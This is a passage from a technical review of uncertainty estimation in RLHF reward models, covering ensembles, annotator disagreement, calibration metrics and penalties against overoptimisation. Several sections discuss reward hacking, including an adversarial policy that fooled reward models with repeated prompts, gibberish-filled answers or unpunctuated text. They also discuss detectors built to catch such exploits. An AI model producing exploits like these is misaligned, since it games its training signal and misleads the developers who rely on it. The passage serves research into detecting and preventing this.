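Another weakness of the overlap measure is that it depends on the distance between the means. Two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 overlap completely if their means are equal, but the measure falls to 0.14 if the means are four points apart. A mediocre response therefore counts as uncertain because many others have similar scores, while a response with an extraordinarily high score, which overoptimisation tends to produce, counts as certain. This dependence is also a simpler explanation of the label-reversal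 test. When half the labels are reversed at random, nothing in the text predicts them, so the means move closer together and the overlap grows even if σ stays the same.

### What a second label on the same pair adds

Most of these difficulties arise because each pair has only one label. Suppose a reward model cannot tell 100 pairs apart, and annotators chose A in 50 of them and B in the other 50. Every choice may have been a coin toss. Or some property that the model doesn't represent, such as whether the argument is sound, may have settled each pair clearly. Or the annotators may belong to two equal groups, one choosing A 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent. A second label on each pair distinguishes these explanations, provided that the developer knows who supplied it:

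| Cause of the even split | Another person gives the same label | The same person gives the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50% | 50% |
| A property the model misses | 100% | 100% |
| Two groups of annotators | 50% | About 90% |

The last column assumes that people don't simply remember their earlier answer. Only the middle case is the model's ignorance, and a second opinion is enough to reveal it. Distinguishing divided groups from careless clicking requires repeated choices by the same people, on the same pair or similar ones.

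A few votes per pair give only a rough estimate of how annotators divide. If annotators are evenly split, the share estimated from five votes has a standard error of 0.22, and all five votes agree one time in 16. Collecting five votes per pair also means that the same budget covers a fifth as many pairs. A developer could collect repeated votes on a sample of the data to learn where disagreement occurs, then train a model to predict disagreement on the rest.

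Evidence from outside reward modelling suggests that training on records of annotators' disagreement helps. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), aleatoric estimates had a correlation of 0.785 with annotators' actual disagreement when the model trained on these records, and 0.523 when it had to infer the noise from ordinary labels. The epistemic estimates hardly changed.

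*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates ignorance from the spread of an ensemble's predictions, and disagreement from the spread of several people's annotations of the same item. This separates the two more cleanly than using one network to estimate both. But a policy in training constantly produces new responses that nobody has annotated, so at that stage a model must again predict the disagreement.

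### Annotators who differ from one another

If the data identify the annotators, a reward model can use that information. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep one reward function for everybody and add a multiplier s, which depends on the annotator's profile:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s × (r(A) − r(B))).

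Liu and colleagues call s the annotator's rationality. If A's score is one point higher than B's, an annotator with s = 2 chooses A 88 per cent of the time and one with s = 0.5 only 62 per cent. At s = 0 the choice is random, and a negative s means the annotator tends to pick the worse response. Doubling s and halving every reward would give the same predictions, so they fix part of the formula for s in advance. They then improve the reward and s alternately, in small steps.

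The method also gives a confidence interval for each reward. This interval resembles the last-layer Laplace estimate but is wider because the multipliers are uncertain too. In simulations where the assumed formula was true, intervals meant to contain the true reward 95 per cent of the time did so in 92 to 95 per cent of trials.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 42,306 pairs from PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The features came from a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. Estimated rationality was higher among people aged 55 to 64 than in the baseline group, and among those somewhat familiar with language models. It was lower among people unsure whether they had ever used one. The intervals around these effects were very narrow, but they were calculated as if all the pairs were independent, even though each person supplied about 28 of them.

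Liu and colleagues also compared two chatbots on 805 prompts, counting a win only if the interval for the difference in reward excluded zero. There were only six more wins than losses. In one example, the two scores were 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for their difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18. These intervals may be too wide. Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two scores, reasoning that the answers come from different chatbots. But both scores use the same estimated weights, so an error in the weight of a shared feature cancels in the difference.

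In best-of-n sampling, choosing the response with the highest lower limit instead of the highest score raised the average score from a separate gold reward model in 17 of 20 comparisons. Both methods used the same reward function in each comparison, so this doesn't show whether modelling the annotators helped.

The more basic problem is that the formula assumes annotators share one reward function and differ only in how reliably they follow it. Suppose most annotators choose the gold necklace 90 per cent of the time and a minority choose the silver one just as consistently. The formula can fit both groups on this question only by giving the minority a multiplier of −1, but the same multiplier would predict that they prefer wrong answers on arithmetic questions. On a mixture of topics, the best fit is a multiplier between the values that would fit each topic alone, so the model treats people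 with different tastes as careless. A high estimated rationality may therefore mean only that a group's tastes match the shared reward function.

### Where the separation breaks down

The entropy decomposition assumes that at least one of the candidate models is roughly right. This assumption fails for circular preferences, which the Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent. Suppose that annotators unanimously prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so with enough data every ensemble member predicts 0.5 for each pair. The decomposition then returns 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, even though the labels contain no randomness and the whole bit results from the choice of formula. More labels would only make the members agree more closely on 0.5. A model that predicts each pair directly, without separate scores, could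 learn the pattern.

Disagreement between groups of annotators causes a subtler error. In the earlier example of two opposed groups, a well-trained ensemble that isn't given the annotator's group also predicts 0.5 and estimates 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty. Adding the group as an input reduces the average entropy to 0.29 bits, so the other 0.71 bits were predictable from the group. These figures are the same as for the divided ensemble, with groups of people in place of ensemble members. The amount of uncertainty that counts as aleatoric therefore depends on the model's inputs, and adding another input might reduce it.

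If a single annotator labelled every pair about jewellery, the labels may be perfectly consistent, and both parts of the uncertainty will then be low even if other people would have chosen differently. No calculation on those labels can detect that disagreement.

A variance head can also be out-of-distribution itself. Its σ is a prediction like any other, and where training data are scarce it may be far too high or too low. An ensemble of mean-and-variance models offers a partial check, because the variance of a score drawn from a randomly chosen member splits into

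average of the members' σ² + variance of the members' μ.

If the ensemble members' means differ widely, the members have not learned how good the response is, so there is little reason to trust their average σ² as a measure of disagreement among annotators. This aleatoric estimate is useful mainly when the epistemic estimate is low, and even then only if the members do not all share the same error.

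Few studies of reward models check the aleatoric and epistemic estimates against each other, but *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) does so for photographs of faces. It compared both estimates with how much annotators disagreed about the expression in each picture. The rank correlation with disagreement was 0.66 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.59 for the epistemic estimate. The epistemic correlation would have been much lower if the two kinds of uncertainty had been cleanly separated, although ambiguous faces may also be rarer in the training data and harder to learn.

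### More labels or a decision

The distinction matters because more labels of the right kind can reduce a model's ignorance, but if annotators disagree, somebody has to decide whose preferences count and by how much.

In ordinary training, this decision is made by default. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if annotators compare all pairs of responses equally often, a reward model that gives each response a single score ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. They illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poor students, but the few with low incomes badly need the information.

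Suppose 80 per cent of users gain one unit of benefit if the chatbot leaves the grant out, and 20 per cent gain ten units if the chatbot includes it. The average benefit is 2 units with the grant and 0.8 without it, but the answer without it wins 80 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has, because each label records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. They also note that Borda count can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

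Penalising the variance is a different decision about whose preferences count. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of the distribution comes close to giving a veto to whoever likes a response least. That is reasonable when the objectors are annotators who watch for harm. In the grant example, it would favour the answer that includes the grant, because a few people lose a great deal when it is left out, but only if the model had learned how large that loss is. On matters of taste, it would favour bland answers that nobody strongly dislikes. Where groups legitimately differ and the chatbot can find out what a user wants, a reward model that takes the user's preferences as an input avoids choosing one ranking for everyone.

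## Do the estimates predict where the reward model is wrong?

A developer who acts on an uncertainty estimate assumes that the reward model's errors are largest where the estimate is high. Many published tests instead measure whether the model's probabilities are well calibrated or whether it can detect unfamiliar text. A reward model can do well on both while its uncertainty estimate is almost unrelated to its errors.

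### Calibration, ranking and detection

A reward model is calibrated if the responses to which it gives a 70 per cent chance of winning do win 70 per cent of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |share of wins in bin m − average prediction in bin m|,

where bin m holds nₘ of the n predictions. Suppose half the predictions are 0.6 and come true 58 per cent of the time, while the other half are 0.9 and come true 80 per cent of the time. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.06.

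Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. If a reward model gives the response it scores higher a probability of 0.7 on every pair, and is right on 70 per cent of them, it has an ECE of zero, but its probabilities don't show which 30 per cent are wrong.

To test whether uncertainty predicts error, one can rank the pairs by uncertainty and by size of error, then compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation ignores scale. For example, multiplying every ensemble member's scores by three would turn a prediction of 0.7 into 0.93 and ruin the calibration, but leave the pairs in the same order of disagreement.

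The standard measure of out-of-distribution detection is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An uncertainty estimate that is high for all Japanese text and low for all English text separates the two languages perfectly, but it would be useless for finding errors if the reward model judged Japanese answers as well as English ones, or if all its mistakes were in English.

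### What counts as an error

A single human label doesn't show how large a reward model's error is. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer response A, a model that predicts exactly 0.7 still disagrees with 30 per cent of the labels. The more relevant quantity is the extra loss from not knowing the true probability, which *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) calls regret. With the logarithmic loss that reward models train on, regret is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the predicted ones. If the true probability is 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 has no regret and a prediction of 0.9 has a regret of 0.15 nats.

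Measuring regret takes many labels for each item, so Paplhám and colleagues used image datasets that have them, including one with about fifty labels for each of 10,000 photographs. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well each one located regret, and again by how well each one detected out-of-distribution images. On the photographs, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 when the out-of-distribution images resembled the training data and 0.04 when they were very different. On a dataset of faces, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. One theoretical reason to expect a mismatch is that the best possible out-of-distribution detector depends only on how common an input is in the in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets, not on whether the model's prediction for it is good.

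An easier test ranks predictions by their total loss against human labels. On the photographs, it ordered the methods almost exactly as regret did (correlation 0.96), but regret made up 69 per cent of the loss there. On one dataset where regret made up only 23 per cent, the correlation fell to 0.25. Preference data probably resemble the second case, because annotators often disagree. Counting a reward model's wrong predictions is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how far its probabilities are from the truth.

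### Gleave and Irving's oracle

Gleave and Irving measured this kind of error without collecting more labels. They trained a reward model, which they called the oracle, on a full dataset of human comparisons between summaries. They then treated its probabilities as the truth, drew new labels at random from them, and trained ensembles on part of the relabelled data. If the oracle gave a summary a 70 per cent chance of winning, the new label had a 70 per cent chance of favouring it. They therefore knew exactly how much noise each label contained.

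The members of each ensemble all started from the same pretrained language model, a small model from DeepMind's Gopher family with 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each member got a new, randomly initialised last layer, and training then updated the whole network. To make the members differ more, Gleave and Irving also trained each one on a random half of the comparisons, with each comparison counted twice. This is a simpler form of bootstrapping than drawing with replacement.

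For each pair of summaries, they measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and uncertainty as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and rose to 0.36 with 42, the highest value they found. It also rose modestly with model size. Bootstrapping seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

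A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in the ranks. If uncertainty and error followed a joint normal distribution, then of two randomly chosen pairs, the one with more disagreement would have the larger error about 62 per cent of the time. With a three-member ensemble the figure would be 58 per cent, and chance would give 50.

Yet the same kind of model was well calibrated when Gleave and Irving trained it on the real human labels. Among predictions made with similar confidence, the share that were correct was close to the predicted probability. Calibration improved with more data and larger models. The 417-million-parameter reward model matched only about 62 per cent of human choices on held-out pairs, so it was often wrong, but it assigned suitably modest probabilities to its predictions. Anyone who checked only calibration would have concluded that the uncertainty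 estimates were good.

The oracle test can't detect mistakes that the oracle shares with the ensemble, because the oracle is also a reward model trained on these comparisons. If both overrate long summaries, for example, the test records no error. The estimates could therefore correlate differently with errors that people would notice.

### No gain from choosing labels

Gleave and Irving also tested whether the estimates help choose which comparisons to label. They hid the labels of 92,858 comparisons and used each method to select 4,096 to reveal. At each step, they drew 16 random pairs and revealed the label of the one the method rated most informative. One method chose the pair on which the ensemble members' predictions varied most. Another, Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and chose the pair that this member scored highest. Over five training runs, neither method produced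 a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice, nor did choosing the pair whose prediction was closest to 0.5.

They considered several explanations:

- The estimates might be fine and the rule for turning them into choices might be at fault. They thought this unlikely to be the whole story, because choosing by variance had worked in earlier experiments with simulated robots and Atari games.
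- The pairs might all be about equally informative, in which case no method could beat random choice by much. Summarising is a narrow task, so they could not rule this out.
- The fixed pool might have contained few informative pairs. A system that wrote new summaries to compare might have found better ones, and later methods have saved labels partly in this way.

They concluded from the low correlation with error that poor estimates were mostly to blame. Paplhám and colleagues' results weaken that inference. On most of their image datasets, using the true regret to choose which images to label was no better than choosing at random, or differed only slightly from it, and an ordinary measure such as the entropy of the prediction generally did better. A label is valuable if it improves predictions on many other inputs, and labeling a strange input with a large error may not do that, so even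 a correlation of 1 in the oracle test would not have guaranteed a gain.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the estimates were poor because the members all started from one pretrained model and were therefore too similar. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to that model, but this also limits how much the members can differ. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead, or building uncertainty into pretraining, for example with dropout. The correlation was still rising at 42 members, and they noted that thousands might be enough, perhaps through a network that generates members' weights from random noise.

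I would expect less from thousands of members than that extrapolation suggests.

With three members, the standard error of the measured variance is as large as the variance itself, and with 42 it is about 22 per cent of the variance. Much of the rise from 0.25 to 0.36 may therefore come from measuring the same spread more precisely. That improvement has a limit, and adding members from the same narrow range does not widen the spread.

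### Four methods on one benchmark

Gleave and Irving tested one kind of ensemble on one task. *RewardUQ* compared four methods under the same conditions: an ensemble of heads, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, dropout and a Bayesian linear head. Its backbones were general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already fine-tuned for reward modelling. It trained each method on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and used RewardBench as the final test.

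Every method gives each response a score r and an uncertainty u, which define a range from r − βu to r + βu. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two responses don't overlap. The two most important quantities are then the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right (CT) and the share on which it is confident and wrong (CF). *RewardUQ* combines them in a ranking score:

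CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a),

where a is the model's accuracy. The score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises confidence in wrong ones. The constant 0.2 sets how much accuracy itself matters. The table applies the formula to four invented models.

| Accuracy | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 0.24 |
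| 70% | 60% | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 80% | 30% | 0.68 |

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on the smallest training set. The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a Skywork model raised both accuracy and the share of confident correct predictions, especially for the two methods that keep the backbone fixed. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that this work could have done better with a backbone already tuned for reward modelling.

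This result partly reflects accuracy, as the invented models show. The third model's predictions are all confident, so its uncertainty estimate is worthless, yet it easily outscores the second, whose estimate is useful. A better backbone can therefore raise the ranking score without making the uncertainty more informative. The score also depends on β, which *RewardUQ* set to 2 for the heads and for dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Halving β makes more predictions confident without changing which responses are the most uncertain.

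Larger backbones brought diminishing returns. Confident correct predictions increased faster than confident mistakes decreased, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

Calibration hardly distinguished the methods. *RewardUQ* reports an ECE below 0.10 in every configuration. It also measures how far the actual share of wins falls outside the predicted bounds, and this error stayed below 0.04. A model can keep this second error low by predicting very wide bounds. One that always predicts bounds of 0 and 1 has no such error, but it is never confident and has a ranking score of zero.

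*RewardUQ* reasonably avoided policy optimisation in order to judge the estimates apart from the many other things that affect a reinforcement-learning run. But RewardBench's responses were not selected for high scores under the reward models being tested, so the results don't show whether any of the four methods would flag a response that exploits its reward model.

### Unfamiliar subjects and languages

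Sun and colleagues found that their model, PURM, gave higher average uncertainty on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese datasets than on ordinary chat. Dataset averages can differ clearly even when individual responses are hard to tell apart. For example, if two bell curves are half a standard deviation apart, the AUROC is only 0.64. Their overlap measure could also make a dataset look uncertain merely because its responses deserve similar scores.

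Xu and colleagues ran a more practical test with their distance-aware reward model. They sent the pairs with the most uncertain scores to a stronger judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and compared the accuracy with that from sending the same number of pairs chosen at random. The judge received 42.5 per cent of the pairs in RewardBench and 44.1 per cent in the harder RM-Bench.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Random pairs to judge | Uncertain pairs to judge | All pairs to judge |
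|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending only the uncertain pairs brought most of the benefit of sending every pair. The estimate clearly helps identify where the reward model is weak, even on data unlike the 6,766 pairs used for training.

The advantage of uncertainty routing over random choice may come largely from sending the judge more pairs on subjects where the reward model is much weaker, and little from finding the errors within each subject. On RM-Bench, the reward model was weak at mathematics and code, where the judge was excellent, and strong on safety, where the judge was hardly better. Sending the judge a random two thirds of the mathematics, code and chat pairs would give accuracies of about 84, 77 and 74 per cent, and uncertainty routing achieved 84, 78 and 73.

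The same problem affects AUROC. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, warns that pooling data from several sources can inflate the score of a detector that only separates easy cases in one source from easy cases in another. It therefore also calculates the AUROC for each source and averages the results. Its detectors are language models that read the responses, and the best three reached a pooled AUROC of 0.96. The weakest reached 0.82 but flagged 35 per cent of harmless responses at the usual threshold, so a detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be useful.

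Pooling over time is also misleading. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied ensembles in a world model, which predicts how a physical scene will develop. One step ahead on familiar scenes, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with error and identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. Both disagreement and error grew over longer predictions, so pooling all the steps made disagreement look like a better predictor of error than it was. The step number alone ranked the errors equally well. In reward modelling, the number of policy training steps could have the same effect, since the policy's responses become less familiar and less reliably scored as training continues.

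### Responses written to fool a reward model

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same data in different orders, with labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. On ordinary responses from the original policy, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was only −0.05. They then trained a policy to write misleading responses that the first model would score highly and the second would score poorly. On those responses the correlation was −0.70, so responses with more disagreement tended to be worse.

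Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative when it is high and mostly noise when it is low. But some of this contrast comes from how they produced the responses. The first model's scores were similar in both sets, so among the adversarial responses disagreement was high mainly where the second model's score was low. The correlation shows that those low scores tended to be right, but not how often both models overrate the same response.

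Disagreement helped confirm suspected failures. Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the first model scored the response above average but the response's gold score was far below the normal range. The adversarial policy's responses met this standard 73 per cent of the time, rising to 93 per cent among those that passed a filter for a high score and unusually high disagreement.

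The method also worked on three leading reward models, with a different reward model providing the second score. Human evaluators confirmed between 79 and 100 per cent of the attacks. One reward model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

These figures cover only failures on which the reward models disagreed. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses bad responses that every model scores highly. The attacks were also not typical of ordinary overoptimisation. When they trained a policy against the first model for three times the optimal duration, fewer than 3 per cent of its responses met the same standard of failure. Most were still good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. An uncertainty estimate that catches gibberish might miss such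 quirks.

### Testing on exploited responses

A fair test would start with responses from policies optimised against the reward model, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n with a large n. Selecting these responses for high disagreement would make the test unfair, because it would remove the cases in which the estimate fails.

The good and bad responses should also have similar reward scores, because otherwise an estimate could succeed just by rising with the score. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compares 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with rewards above 0.85. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, so the score did not help tell them apart. A detector trained on the reward model's internal representations gave the genuine responses an average probability of 0.89 of being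 genuine, and the exploits 0.21. The detector is not an uncertainty estimate, but researchers could test an ensemble's disagreement in the same way.

The comparison should use responses to the same prompt, from the same stage of training and of similar length. Ensemble disagreement would also have to predict the reward model's errors better than simple measures do, such as the response's length or how improbable it was under the original policy. If it doesn't, a KL penalty might work as well with less compute.

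People, or at least a model unrelated to the reward model, have to judge the quality of the responses. Several people should judge each response, so that one they disagree about is not mistaken for an exploit.

The results should include how many exploits the estimate misses at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Suppose 2 per cent of responses are exploits, and the estimate flags 80 per cent of them along with 10 per cent of the other responses. Its AUROC would be about 0.93, but only one flagged response in seven would be an exploit. The missed exploits matter more for training than the false alarms, because a policy that loses reward for flagged responses will learn to produce the exploits that the estimate misses. The test should therefore be repeated on responses from a policy trained with that penalty.

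## Does penalising uncertainty stop a policy from exploiting the reward model?

Penalising uncertainty has stopped overoptimisation in some experiments with best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further from its starting point, it has reduced overoptimisation, but training has often still needed a KL penalty. Disagreement between ensemble members predicts errors only weakly on ordinary responses, but penalising it can still work if it is high on the responses that would otherwise score highest.

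### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Suppose five reward models with a common zero score two responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.004 | 2.998 |
| B | 6, 5, 1, 6, 5 | 4.6 | 1 | 3.44 | 2.88 |

The mean prefers B, while the minimum and the variance penalty prefer A.

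Averaging the members' scores reduces the effect of one member's error but doesn't remove it. If one member of a five-member ensemble overrates a response by ten points, the mean still rises by two, and a policy can exploit that.

Taking the ensemble's lowest score removes the error completely as long as one member scores the response correctly. This method has no weight to tune, but it becomes more conservative as the ensemble grows. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the method to ensembles of policies trained directly on preference pairs. It derives a reward from each policy, sets that reward's zero point for each prompt using responses that the policy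 did not train on, and takes the lowest reward.

The variance penalty uses every member's score, but the result depends on the penalty's weight. In the example, B wins if the weight is below about 0.47. A suitable weight also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a weight that suits one ensemble may not suit another.

A variance penalty can also leave moderate exploits profitable. Suppose four members overrate a worthless response by g points, and the fifth correctly gives it zero. With a weight of 0.5, the penalised score is

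0.8g − 0.08g².

This peaks at 2 points when g is 5 and falls below zero only when g exceeds 10. The minimum is zero for any g.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are special or limiting cases of one formula:

r′ = −b log E[exp(−r/b)].

Here E is the average over the members' scores, or over any other distribution of plausible scores, and a smaller b means more caution.

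The derivation imagines an adversary who wants the response to look as bad as possible. Normally each member has the same weight, and p denotes these equal weights. The adversary can choose other weights Q, but pays for moving away from p. The adversary therefore minimises

E_Q[r] + b × KL(Q ‖ p),

where E_Q is the average under the new weights. Let C = E[exp(−r/b)], and let Q* be the weights p × exp(−r/b)/C, which favour the members with low scores. Taking logarithms gives r = −b log C − b log(Q*/p). Substituting this for r turns the adversary's total into

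−b log C + b × KL(Q ‖ Q*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the adversary does best by choosing Q = Q*. The total is then −b log C, which is the formula.

When b is large, changing the weights is too expensive, and the result tends to the mean. When b is small, the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score, and the result tends to the minimum. With n members it is never more than b log n above the minimum. If the scores have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/b) is exp(−μ/b + σ²/(2b²)), so

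r′ = μ − σ²/(2b).

This is the variance penalty with a weight of 1/(2b). The table applies both versions to the example.

| b | A, exact formula | B, exact formula | B, mean − variance/(2b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.00 | 4.41 | 4.43 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.56 | 2.88 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 2.98 | 1.16 | −12.60 |

At b = 0.1, the variance version gives B a score of −12.6, although no member scored it below 1. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an invented ensemble in which eight members score a suspicious response highly and two do not. They still recommend the variance version for small ensembles. With five members, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent, and finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. The exact formula also tends not to be cautious enough when it uses only a few sampled scores.

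Hahami and colleagues propose setting b equal to β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, as a default that needs no tuning. This can be extremely cautious. With β at 0.01, which worked well in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the variance penalty would have a weight of 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that did best in their best-of-n tests. Hahami and colleagues note that b and β have different roles and need not be equal, but if they are set separately, the developer must again choose a weight.

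Developers can also choose whether to penalise or reward uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula, b log E[exp(r/b)], by averaging over the possible scores without an adversary. Its result is never below the mean, so it rewards uncertainty, and with b = 1 it gives B a score of 5.40. A developer who maximises expected reward would use the mean, because the reward enters that objective linearly. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify a penalty. A penalty makes sense if the ensemble's average is too high on the responses that optimisation selects, or if a bad response does more harm than an equally good one does good.

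The paper is purely theoretical, with no trained reward models or policies, so it does not show that the exact formula or the default weight gives better results than the older rules.

### The 2023 experiments with Pythia models

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these rules on language models, using Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models were Pythia models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model. It labelled pairs of the policy's responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained some proxies on these labels and others on a copy with 25 per cent of the labels flipped. The proxies predicted 60 to 75 per cent of held-out labels correctly.

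For best-of-n sampling, they drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on A100 processors. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three ways of combining five members beat the average result from a single member. The final gold score was up to about 30 per cent higher with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

The mean also produced large gains, so much of the improvement apparently came from averaging alone. But when labels were noisy, the gold score declined at large n under the mean and not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

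Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where Coste and colleagues trained policies for 3,000 steps with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation and gave better final policies than using the mean or a single reward model, but the gold score still fell. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped the decline without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a coefficient of 0.2, which limited the policy's performance.

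The penalty did change what the policy learned. When labels were noisy and the policy maximised the mean, the variance between members grew by a factor of about 2.5 during training. With a variance penalty of weight 0.1, it grew by only about 20 per cent.

Some overoptimisation remained even when PPO optimised the minimum of the five reward models' scores. The minimum overrates a response only if every model does, so PPO had probably found responses that all five overrated. Best-of-n has less opportunity to do this because it can only choose among responses sampled from the original policy. Some PPO runs moved the policy by more than 150 nats, compared with at most 8.4 for best-of-n, although the two distances were measured differently.

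The gains persisted with larger proxy reward models and with more training data. Coste and colleagues called for tests with larger language models and other datasets. Later work on Laplace approximations, AdvPO and diverse LoRA ensembles extended the idea to other estimates of uncertainty. But support for the penalty itself is mixed, because Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation made hardly any difference.

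### Penalising movement towards uncertain responses

Uncertainty can also change the KL penalty instead of the reward. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, maximise the policy's average of

R − βσ² log(π/π₀),

where R is a response's estimated reward, σ² is the variance of that estimate, and π and π₀ are the response's probabilities under the new and original policies. Making a response more likely costs more if its reward is uncertain. If σ² is the same for every response, this is an ordinary KL penalty.

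They state that the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(R/(βσ²)) and rescales. This can't be exactly right, because it depends on the arbitrary zero of the scores. Suppose two responses both score 2, with variances of 1 and 4. With β = 1, the formula favours the more certain one, by a factor of 7.4 to 1.6. Subtracting 4 from every score turns both scores into −2, and the formula then favours the uncertain response, by 0.61 to 0.14. The exact solution is

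π/π₀ = exp((R − m)/(βσ²) − 1),

where m is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. If every score shifts, m shifts by the same amount, and the policy stays the same. The mistake affects only the formula for the solution, since training uses the original objective.

Banerjee and Gopalan tested a version of the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which continued the openings of film reviews by up to ten tokens. Ten linear heads on a frozen backbone of 2 billion parameters supplied the rewards and their variance. They trained 40 policies with this method and compared them with ordinary PPO policies, adjusting β so that both groups moved equally far from the original model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model then scored the results.

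The original policy scored 0.19. The ordinary policies averaged 0.34 and the variance-aware ones only 0.22, so the variance-aware policies lost most of the gain. Their scores also varied less, with a variance of 0.012 compared with 0.06 for the ordinary policies. These figures don't clearly support Banerjee and Gopalan's description of the variance-aware method as a lower-risk alternative. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, about 39 per cent of the variance-aware policies would score below the original, compared with 27 per cent of the ordinary ones.

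The follow-up, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), reported more favourable results after training 80 policies with each method. With GPT-2 and a ten-member ensemble, the variance-aware policies averaged 0.34 and the ordinary ones 0.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. But only 5 per cent of the variance-aware policies did worse than the original policy, compared with 29 per cent of the ordinary ones.

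They also ran six comparisons without an ensemble. A large language model gave each response a range of plausible scores, training used a random score from that range, and evaluation used its midpoint. The average results were again almost the same, while the variance between policies was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the new method. These runs test protection against random noise, not overoptimisation, because the training score was correct on average for every response and so the policy had no systematic error to exploit.

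The benefit also depends on uncertainty differing between responses. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the scoring scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the uncertainty became more uniform. The ratio of the ordinary policies' variance to that of the variance-aware policies then fell from 4.5 to 1.8.

### Newer methods without an ensemble

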